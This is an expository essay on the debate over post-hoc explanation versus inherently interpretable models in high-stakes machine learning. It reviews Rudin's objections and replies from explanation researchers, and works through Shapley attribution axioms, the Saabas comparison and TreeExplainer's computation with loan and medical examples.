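# Defenses of Post-Hoc Explanation Against the Call to Abandon Black-Box Models

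## The call to abandon black boxes and the terms of the dispute

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, how doctors treat a patient and who goes free on bail. Many of these models are black boxes, which people cannot follow either because the formula is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Most of the dispute among researchers is about the complicated ones. Someone who wants to know why such a model gave a certain output can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behavior produced after training, without changing the model. Or they can replace the black box with an inherently interpretable (or glass-box) model, whose designer constrains its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output.

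Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treated these as competing ideas and warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that nobody should settle for an explained black box when a decision deeply affects someone's life. Most later writers cite the 2019 journal version.

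The dispute continues. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists ten publications that advise against explanation methods in high-stakes settings, but proposes keeping the methods and attaching instructions on how far to rely on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the criticism to language models. It argues that because ordinary training rewards only good prediction, a post-hoc method may work on the resulting model but is not guaranteed to.

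### One loan application, explained several ways

Suppose a bank uses a large ensemble of decision trees to predict each applicant's risk of default, and turns one applicant down. A global explanation describes the model's behavior across all applicants, for instance with a curve of predicted risk against income. A local explanation covers only this refusal, for instance by attributing it mostly to her debts.

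A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. The bank could fit a four-question decision tree to the ensemble's approvals and refusals and show people the tree. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. If the tree and the ensemble agree on 90 out of 100 applicants, the tree has 90% fidelity by the crudest measure. That measure doesn't show whether the two use the same features.

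LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a surrogate for a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model whatever, since it needs only inputs and outputs. The program makes many altered copies of the application by blanking out entries at random and runs each copy through the bank's model. It then fits a linear model with a handful of terms to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. In symbols, for an applicant $x$, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimizes

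$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $\pi_x$ the weighting by closeness, $\mathcal{L}$ the error that $g$ makes in imitating $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ a penalty on complexity. The applicant might get a list with three entries: high debt and a missed payment against her, a long time in the same job in her favor.

SHAP also produces a list of attributions, each a number giving one feature's share in a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took these shares from cooperative game theory, where a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the features. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If the average predicted risk is 20% and this applicant's is 35%, SHAP might divide the 15 points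 into +12 for debt, +6 for a short credit history and −3 for income. The calculation needs a value function, a rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the known features, which in practice they had to approximate.

For images, the usual tool is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a gradient-based version, which marks the pixels where a small change would most alter the score for a given class. If a mortgage lender's model values houses from photographs, the map might highlight the roof. The map is strictly local, and Lipton pointed out that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

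Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without examining the inside of the model. A counterfactual explanation gives a change, ideally the smallest possible, that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000. Rudin objects that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant to make. Saving money may be easier for her than finding a better-paid job, or the reverse, and the bank rarely knows which.

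An inherently interpretable credit model could be just a list of grounds for refusal. Rudin's example refuses applicants with a short credit history and a bad past trade, with four or more bad past trades, or with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. A refused applicant can find the ground that applied to her, which is the rule the model actually used.

### Five objections to explained black boxes

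Rudin starts with accuracy, because there is little reason to explain a black box if an interpretable model predicts as well. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of late payments. She holds that logistic regression or a short rule list often does about as well on such data as a neural network. She supports this with her own account of a single project, predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. She reports that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

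She also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models in many fields. A finite dataset often admits many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and she hypothesizes that a large set probably contains a readable model. She grants that deep learning has a major advantage for images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks.

The central objection in the dispute concerns fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and the model could be discarded. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases. When an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust it and therefore, Rudin concludes, cannot trust the black box either.

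The 90% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any method. Proponents of post-hoc explanation had already largely granted that perfect fidelity takes the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and they asked only for fidelity near the case being explained. The dilemma seems weakest for such local explanations, because a reason for one decision can be exact and still far shorter than the model. In an example from Rudin's own appendix, the list of grounds for refusal could run to hundreds, but the applicant would need to see only one. Her example is a model made of rules, though, where such a reason can be found. It doesn't follow that LIME or SHAP can extract one from an ensemble of trees.

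Part of Rudin's fidelity objection applies even when the surrogate's outputs match the model's. A surrogate could predict the bank's refusals well from an applicant's neighborhood even though the model uses only income, because the two are correlated. Rudin makes this criticism of the news organization ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

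She also complains that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label hide this. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare the saliency map to an estate agent who tells a client that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't say how.

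The remaining two objections concern how people use black-box models. People who make high-stakes decisions often know things that are not in the database, and with a black box they have no good way to judge how much that knowledge should shift the score. A loan officer who hears that an applicant starts a new job next month cannot tell how far to lower the predicted risk, or whether another input already reflects the news. Rudin's own example is a judge who has to combine the COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current charge, and who may not know that the score leaves this out.

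Finally, a black box with an explanation attached is a complicated system that can fail in many places. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). Anyone looking for a fault must also troubleshoot two models, because when the output and the explanation look odd together, either could be wrong. The typing errors are an argument against long questionnaires, since they would also affect a readable model with 130 inputs. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. But the difficulty of troubleshooting two models does count against explanations themselves.

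### What Rudin proposes, and where she allows a black box

Her alternative is to make readability part of the training problem. For rule-based models she minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}$$

where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, the model gains another rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. One result for re-arrest is a list of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

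Scoring systems, which are closely related, add up small whole-number points, as a bank might add a point for each missed payment and subtract one for a long credit history. In Rudin's re-arrest example, five yes-or-no items give a total between −1 and 4, which corresponds to a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. Additive models are less constrained. They sum one learned curve per feature, such as one for income and one for debt, and sometimes include terms for pairs of features. An additive model won a recognition prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organizers had asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

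Case-based models compare a new case with stored ones. A lender's model would refuse an applicant because she resembles particular past borrowers who defaulted. Rudin describes image networks that learn prototypical parts, such as the head of a certain sparrow, and classify a photograph by how closely its parts resemble them. Because the network itself calculates these similarities to classify the photograph, nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards.

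She acknowledges three difficulties with this approach. Finding the best sparse model is computationally hard, someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable, and a company that sells a three-line rule has no obvious way to keep charging for it.

The call to abandon black boxes is also narrower than its title suggests. Rudin accepts them as a step in data analysis, for example to find out how accurate a readable model should be. Rudin and colleagues add that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and where a person can check the output, as when software outlines the chambers of a heart. Rudin's main policy proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable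 methods are on the same task. She had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she accepts that one could exist.

### The four replies

Explanation researchers have answered in four main ways.

1. **Deployed models must be debugged and audited as they are.** The evidence consists of experiments that plant a fault and test whether explanations reveal it, audits of real systems, interviews with practitioners, and the law.
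2. **Shapley attributions rest on axioms.** Theorems decide what the axioms guarantee, and also where attributions that satisfy them mislead.
3. **Readable models need explaining too.** Proofs bear on this, as do counts of superfluous conditions in real decision trees and rule lists.
4. **Simple model classes are less transparent than they look.** Formal results test this in principle, and experiments with people reading simple models test it in practice.

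The argument that post-hoc explanations help with debugging predates the call to abandon black boxes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier separating Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, with 94% accuracy on held-out data, relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". Rudin partly concedes the point. She discusses a neural network that had picked up the word "portable" on chest x-rays, and says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. However, an auditor may not get honest explanations. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), a company whose interests differ from those of the people it judges can choose among many possible explanations without anyone noticing.

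Lundberg and Lee showed that exactly one additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable. This counters the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, but a list of numbers may still leave too much out.

Rudin and colleagues wrote that anyone who builds an interpretable model does not need LIME or SHAP. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) disagree in *No silver bullet*. A decision tree's path to a refusal can include conditions that made no difference to the outcome, and they argue that a person reading the tree will usually fail to identify them. Lundberg and Lee are closer to Rudin on this point because they call a simple model its own best explanation.

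Doubts about simple models also predate Rudin's essay. Lipton argued that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He noted that even a linear model's weights can change depending on which other variables are included. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age.

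Accuracy benchmarks matter in a different way, because they test Rudin's opening claim. If readable models are as accurate as black boxes, there is much less reason to build new black boxes, but the ones already in use still need auditing. Whether post-hoc methods can help with that depends on whether an imperfect account of a model is worth having. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that it is, even when it does not reproduce the model's reasoning.

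## Arguments that an approximate explanation is still worth having

Rudin's fidelity objection is that an explanation either duplicates the model or is sometimes wrong. Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that an explanation can be worth having even if it doesn't match the model perfectly.

### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

The simplest reply is that an explanation only has to answer a question about the model, not reproduce it. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know something specific, such as whether a higher income would have changed a refusal. A true answer can leave out almost everything else about the model. So an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, and the dilemma conflates the two.

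Some kinds of post-hoc explanation are accurate about the model. If a bank's model rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 but accepts the same applicant when the bank reruns it with £45,000, then "you would have got the loan at £45,000" is true of the model, however many trees it contains. A curve of average predicted risk at each level of income also summarizes the model's actual outputs.

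Attributions are harder to defend in this way. "Her debts counted most" is a claim about how the model reached its output, but LIME bases it on a surrogate that may use different features from the model. If the claim is false, calling it a partial truth does not defend it. Even a true answer may be of little use, as Rudin argued about counterfactuals.

### The comparison with human experts

Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard than doctors. They point out that human experts often give reasons that differ from the process that led to their judgment, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway. Experts' explanations can also be biased and make listeners overconfident.

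One possible reason is that people rely on the doctor's training, her record, and the chance to ask her a follow-up question, and not on her explanation at all. If so, the comparison supports trusting a well-tested model but gives little support for trusting the explanation attached to it. The comparison also leaves out Rudin's claim that a hospital can often replace a model with one whose reasoning it can read, which it cannot do with a doctor. Where she is right, a stricter standard for software seems reasonable.

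A footnote in the same article contains an example that supports the other side. A manager rejects a technical upgrade because it threatens his own role, but says that the budget is too small. The small budget may be a good reason to reject the upgrade, but he would still say no if the budget grew, so his colleagues cannot use the stated reason to decide what to do next. Similarly, if a bank tells a refused borrower that her debts were the reason when the model actually used something correlated with them, she may pay off the debts and be refused again.

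*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues from the same comparison that a post-hoc explanation could be easier to check than a human one, because researchers can systematically inspect a network's internal states but not an expert's intuition. This seems to me the better version of the argument, though it only helps where somebody does the checking.

### Idealized models in science

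A more philosophical defense is that understanding does not require truth. Philosophers call the requirement that an explanation be true "factivity". Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts that explanations of black boxes mostly cannot meet it, because nobody can trace a particular decision through a network's hidden layers. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding instead, since scientists routinely gain it from models that are literally false, such as the frictionless surfaces physicists use to study motion. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez thinks a simple surrogate can play the same role for a black box.

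Hatherley and colleagues quote this argument with approval, but they defend functional understanding instead, such as the ability to predict how the output will change when an input changes. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this kind of understanding. Páez holds that functional understanding falls short of the field's goal. He wants people to grasp the inner workings of the whole system, and argues that approximate models are the best way to achieve this.

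He also notes that philosophers still dispute whether falsehoods can help anyone understand why a particular thing happened, which is what a refused applicant wants to know. The appeal to idealization is therefore stronger for an analyst studying a global surrogate than for an applicant reading a local explanation. This is awkward for the defenders, because local explanations seemed most likely to escape Rudin's dilemma.

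A physicist who ignores friction knows she has done so and roughly when it will matter, but a list of three attributions comes with no such warning. Sullivan (2024) asks when a departure from the truth is a successful idealization rather than a deceptive distortion, and proposes looking beyond fidelity to the norms and practices around a model's limitations and appropriate use. By that standard, the same SHAP values might be acceptable in a laboratory but deceptive in a refusal letter.

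*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) also observes that simple and full-scale scientific models both describe something in the world, whereas a surrogate describes another model. This makes surrogates easier to check in one respect, because the bank can query its own model as often as it likes. But a surrogate that passes every such check still describes the bank's model, and may be a poor account of why borrowers default.

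### From the model to the world

Scientists who use explanations usually want to learn about the world from the model, and Oh argues that post-hoc methods can help them do so. He uses "mediated understanding" to mean knowledge that comes from combining a model's behavior with interpretability methods, expertise in the field and empirical tests. An explanation suggests a hypothesis, scientists test it, and the result guides their choice of the next explanation. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation is presented as true only within stated limits, as a simplified scientific model is.

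His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Their best model focused on alpha and delta cells and on nerve structures, although most accounts of the disease center on the insulin-producing beta cells. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain these hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells in micrometers and, controlling for age, sex and body mass index, found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in diabetic patients.

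The researchers tested the association with fat cells by measuring the tissue itself, so it would stand even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. This is a good argument for using explanations as a source of hypotheses. It is harder to apply to a loan refusal, where the applicant gets the explanation and nobody runs a further test.

Oh also answers Rudin by arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect match with reality should accept an explanation's imperfect match with a model. But an explained black box adds a second gap, between the explanation and the model, to the gap between model and world that an interpretable model already has. Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case study and gives no measurable criterion for when the bounds on an explanation are good enough. Without one, a user who accepts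 "bounded factivity" still can't tell whether a particular explanation's bounds are good enough.

Two years later he narrowed the claim. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe scientific use of explanations as a chain, in which each item approximates the one to its left:

$$\text{phenomenon}\;\leftarrow\;\text{model}\;\leftarrow\;\text{explanation}$$

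Scientists judge a model by its reliability, or whether its predictions match what happens, and an explanation by its faithfulness, or whether it matches the model. Oh and Jin use three cases to argue that even perfect scores on both would not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest x-rays. Saliency methods correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was faithful, but recognizing that a side marker is not a sign of disease required knowledge of radiology.

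Suppose the misleading feature, perhaps the way technicians position patients, accompanies the disease in every population that anyone can test. A model that relies on positioning and a model that relies on pathology would then give identical predictions on all the available data, so further validation on such data could not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to create that case deliberately, and they would need to know beforehand what to vary.

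Finally, suppose a model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can compute the same function by different internal steps, and perhaps only one of them, if either, resembles the mechanism in nature. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who believes the explanation of the model that resembles the mechanism has a true belief, but only by luck. Oh and Jin conclude that the chain can suggest how a phenomenon might work, given outside corroboration, but cannot alone establish how it actually works.

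The argument favors interpretable models less than it might seem to. A rule list that predicted re-arrest perfectly would be a faithful description of itself, but it still wouldn't show what causes re-arrest. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want to understand the model itself. An auditor who wants to know whether a network uses side markers needs a faithful explanation and a way to confirm it, and the x-ray researchers had both.

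### Questioning a model and reassuring its users

The most direct answer to Rudin centers on auditors and developers. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide explanation research into two cultures. "BLUE" explanations are for people who use a model or are affected by its decisions, such as patients and bank customers. They serve responsibility, legal duties, trust and ethics, and must be simple. "RED" explanations are for experts who study data, explore models and debug them. They must be faithful but can be complicated. The colors also refer to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

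According to Biecek and Samek, Rudin's criticism concerns the BLUE aims. She objects to organizations that use explanations to mask or justify models that may not work. Developers who question a model have a different purpose, and Biecek and Samek want them to question every type of model, especially in high-stakes decisions. They trace much of the confusion to five fallacies, which affect Rudin's case to different degrees.

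The first fallacy is that models are either interpretable or black boxes. Linear models and decision trees with many variables can be very hard to analyze, and Biecek and Samek think ten parameters are enough to cause difficulty. This counts against the claim that every tree is readable. The objection does not apply to Rudin's three-rule list, since she penalizes size for this reason, but a list with hundreds of grounds for refusal would not be easy to understand as a whole.

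Biecek and Samek also reject the search for a single best explanation method. Methods measure different things, such as a feature's relevance, the output's sensitivity to it or its interaction with other features, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that clinicians need grounds for accepting an output, a way to detect discrimination and a way to resolve disagreements with the system, and that no single remedy need cover all three. Rudin's remedy could still work, because a readable model might help with all three where it is accurate enough. But a developer looking for faults may still gain from using several kinds of explanation.

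Another fallacy is the belief that methods should approximate a "true explanation." Researchers in medical imaging often score a saliency map by its overlap with an expert's outline of the tumor. But if the map highlights something else, the network may be relying on the wrong part of the image, in which case the map has exposed a fault. This point is right, but it doesn't weaken Rudin's standard, because she compares explanations with the model's computation, not with an expert's opinion. One decision may also have several equally valid explanations, as Biecek and Samek add, but each would still have to be faithful to that computation.

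The remaining two fallacies are that user studies are the ultimate test of a method, and that explanations exist to increase users' trust. Engineers who debug a model before release don't need evidence that laypeople like the explanation. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by its measurable benefit to the people it is for. They largely agree with Rudin about trust, since they accept that explanations can give lay users unfounded confidence.

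Much of Rudin's case survives the distinction between explanations for developers and explanations for the public. Biecek and Samek themselves say that faithfulness matters most to developers, so the fidelity objection applies to both kinds of explanation. However, an error has different consequences for a developer, who can test a false alarm, for instance by swapping the side markers, and move on. A missed fault is more serious, because an explanation that shows no problem gives the developer no reason to look further. Developers also still have two models to troubleshoot, and better debugging doesn't help a loan officer who has to combine a score with outside knowledge.

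The distinction is also between purposes, and the tools overlap. Biecek and Samek place SHAP in both cultures, so numbers that an engineer computed for debugging could end up in a letter to a customer. They also expect that companies may keep the best debugging tools secret for competitive reasons, which would leave outside auditors without them.

### Objections from medicine, and a reply

In medicine, the sharpest criticism of explanations comes from authors who do not want to give up black boxes. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that the reasons given in a post-hoc explanation need not be the actual reasons for the model's output, or be causally related to them. Doctors who read the explanation learn little about how the model works but feel that they understand it. Babic, Gerke and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding" and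 consider it worse than openly using a black box, because it can make doctors overconfident. They share Lipton's worry about unstable explanations, and add that after a mistake, investigators may have to piece together partial explanations of several black-box components.

Hatherley and colleagues can answer that a doctor who gets better at predicting the model's behavior has understood something real, even if she doesn't know how it works inside. That answers the objection that her understanding is empty, but not the objection that it feels deeper than it is. The disagreement is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use approximations to generate testable hypotheses or improve a system, which covers much of what Oh, and Biecek and Samek, defend. Babic and colleagues are arguing against a rule that would require explanations before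 a medical device can be marketed.

Their own proposals depend on the task. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, they put accuracy first and want well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They compare this to a doctor prescribing an approved drug without knowing its trial results. For a system that decides which kidney patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would accept lower accuracy to use an interpretable model, so that the procedure is fair.

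Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object that knowing how a model reached its output is different from having good reason to accept it. This objection would apply even to a perfectly faithful explanation. A saliency map may correctly show that the network responded to a shadow on the lung, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumor. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorously validating the model instead, and caution against requiring explainability.

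Hatherley and colleagues note that this is a limit of explanations in general. It also applies to Rudin's rule lists, since someone who can read a rule still needs data on how often it is right. They reply that a doctor can combine a post-hoc explanation with information about who built the system, how well it performs and where it fails. This seems correct, but the justification then comes mostly from the added information.

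In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue that hospitals can have both explanation and validation. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that trial patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts. They say that the vast majority of models are ruled out this way before testing, but they cite no evidence for it. They also dispute the comparison of medical AI with drugs, suggesting that it may be more like a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because some of its failures require a user who knows how it works.

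The reply to Ghassemi and colleagues about individual patients depends on the type of data. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the network recognized a kidney. But each entry in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can consider whether the prediction makes sense.

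That distinction is useful, but it helps least with images, where deep learning has its clearest advantage. Health records are structured data, and Rudin says readable models do about as well as black boxes on data of that kind. A plausible list of features may also be unfaithful to the model, and a doctor who finds glucose on the list can't tell from the list alone. Cinà and colleagues also count inherently interpretable models as explainable AI, and two of their examples of success are such models, so Rudin could accept part of their defense.

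### Where the arguments need evidence

Most of these positions depend on factual assumptions. The appeal to idealization works only if users know when to discount an explanation. The case for debugging works only if explanations reveal faults that nobody already suspects, and Rudin's preference for replacing black boxes is justified only if readable models perform as well on the task at hand. Experiments can test these assumptions, but their results cannot determine how much accuracy a hospital should give up so that patients competing for a dialysis machine can read the rule that ranks them.

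## The axioms behind Shapley attributions, with a worked example

To check the claim that a refused applicant's debts "counted most", we need to define what it means for a feature to count. Shapley attributions come with a definition and justify it with axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet.

### The Shapley formula

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. For one applicant it outputs a default risk of 0.10 when neither feature is known, 0.30 when only her income is known, 0.20 when only her debt is known, and 0.60 when both are. An attribution has to divide the rise of 0.50 between the two features. The division depends on which feature comes first:

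| Order | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Each feature raises the risk more when it comes second, because the model treats the combination of this income and this debt as worse than the two taken separately. Nothing in the model favors one order over the other, so the Shapley value averages them. For $M$ features the formula is

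$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that excludes feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in that group. $v$ is the value function, so the square bracket is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) explain in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that the fraction is the proportion of all $M!$ feature orderings in which the members of $S$ come first and $i$ comes directly after them. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ that contains one feature, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other features.

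### Why the axioms allow only one answer

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and must share what they earn. In machine learning the features are the players, and a group's earnings are $v(S)$ minus the output with nothing known. *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists his three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** If the players outside some group never affect the earnings, the members of that group share the whole amount.
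- **Symmetry.** Relabeling the players relabels their shares and changes nothing else.
- **Linearity.** A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of her shares in each.

Modern authors usually split the efficiency axiom in two. One part requires the shares to add up to the total. The other, the dummy axiom, requires that a player who never contributes receives nothing. Laberge and Pequignot compare the shares to salaries: employees who do no work earn nothing, equally productive employees earn the same, and someone with jobs at two companies receives both salaries.

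The loan example shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. Subtracting the starting value of 0.10 leaves a game that is the sum of three simpler ones. The first has value 0.20 whenever income is known, the second has value 0.10 whenever debt is known, and the third has value 0.20 only when both are known. Efficiency gives the first game's value to income and the second's to debt. In the third game the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them 0.10. By linearity, the shares add up to 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. Every game splits in exactly one way into pieces like these, so the same argument determines the shares for any number of features.

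Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even if they apply only to one game, its subgames, and the sums and differences of those subgames. This matters for a bank that has a single model and sees no reason to care how shares behave across all possible games.

Lundberg and Lee used different conditions. They considered explanations of the form

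$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is known and 0 if it is not. "Local accuracy" requires the sum to equal the model's output when all of the applicant's features are known. "Missingness" gives nothing to a feature that is missing from the input. "Consistency" compares two models: if a feature's contribution is at least as large in the second model, whichever other features are known, then its attribution must not be smaller there.

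The proof relies mainly on consistency. If a feature makes the same contributions in two models, the condition applies in both directions, so the feature must get the same attribution in both. In a game made of several simple pieces, a feature that plays no part in one piece makes the same contributions after that piece is removed, so it keeps the attribution it has in the simpler game. The features that appear in every piece are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

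That last step uses symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that it isn't. A method that always adds the features in the same order has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. But for a product of three features, each equal to 1, it gives nearly all the credit to the last one, while the Shapley value gives each a third. In the loan example, a method that always adds income first would report 0.20 for income and 0.30 for debt, reversing their ranking. The three properties therefore single out the Shapley value only when combined with symmetry. Requiring symmetry is easy to accept, since few people would defend an attribution that depends on the order of the columns in the data.

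### An older method that fails the consistency test

Consistency has practical consequences for models built from decision trees. An earlier method, the Saabas method, follows one case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, tested it on two small trees that score the risk of a disease. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Tree B gives the same scores, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. Tree A splits on fever first and tree B on cough first, and in each tree equal numbers of cases reach the four leaves.

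For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions work out as follows:

| Tree | Average output | Output for this patient | Saabas: fever, cough | SHAP: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |
| B | 25 | 90 | 40, 25 | 30, 35 |

Cough has a larger effect in tree B, yet the Saabas method cuts its credit from 40 to 25, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35. The Saabas method does the Shapley calculation for only one order, the order in which the tree tests the features, and that order differs between the two trees. An analyst who used the Saabas method to compare two versions of a model could conclude that the new version relies less on cough when it actually relies on cough more.

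Lundberg and colleagues also showed tree A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal division. This is some evidence that people find symmetry natural, but the tree was small enough to read in full, so the result doesn't show that people who see Shapley values for a large ensemble will understand what the ensemble does.

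### Computing the values for an ensemble of trees

The formula sums over every group of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of groups, so thirty features make more than a billion. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable AI for Trees* that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method avoids this kind of growth for every model.

One way around the problem is to approximate. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's returns the Shapley values if it uses squared error, no penalty on complexity, and the weights

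$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of known features. LIME's own weights are heuristic and do not produce the Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, works for any model, but with many features it can try only a sample of the groups, so the answers vary somewhat from run to run.

TreeExplainer, the method in *Explainable AI for Trees*, avoids sampling by using the structure of trees. To find $v(S)$ for a single group, a program works down from the top of the tree. It follows the applicant's branch when the tree tests a known feature, and when the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Repeating this for every group would still take exponential time.

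TreeExplainer instead sends all the groups down the tree together. At each branch, it records the proportion of groups of each size that reach it. It tracks the sizes separately because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on $|S|$. If a path tests the same feature twice, the program undoes the first update before making the second, so the feature counts only once. At each leaf, it uses the recorded proportions to calculate how much the leaf's value adds to or subtracts from the attribution of each feature on the path.

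The axioms help explain why this is possible. A leaf's contribution depends only on the features the tree tests on the way to it, so every other feature is a dummy for that leaf, and the program can ignore it. Linearity allows the program to add the results over all leaves and trees. Laberge and Pequignot build their correctness proof on these two facts. The proof covers one version of the algorithm, and they say they wrote it because the original paper presented the algorithms without a proof.

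For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of at most $D$, the running time falls from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With $M = 100$ features and trees of depth $D = 10$, this replaces a factor of about $10^{30}$ with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining such a model with 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds. They estimate that methods for arbitrary models would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance results on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features.

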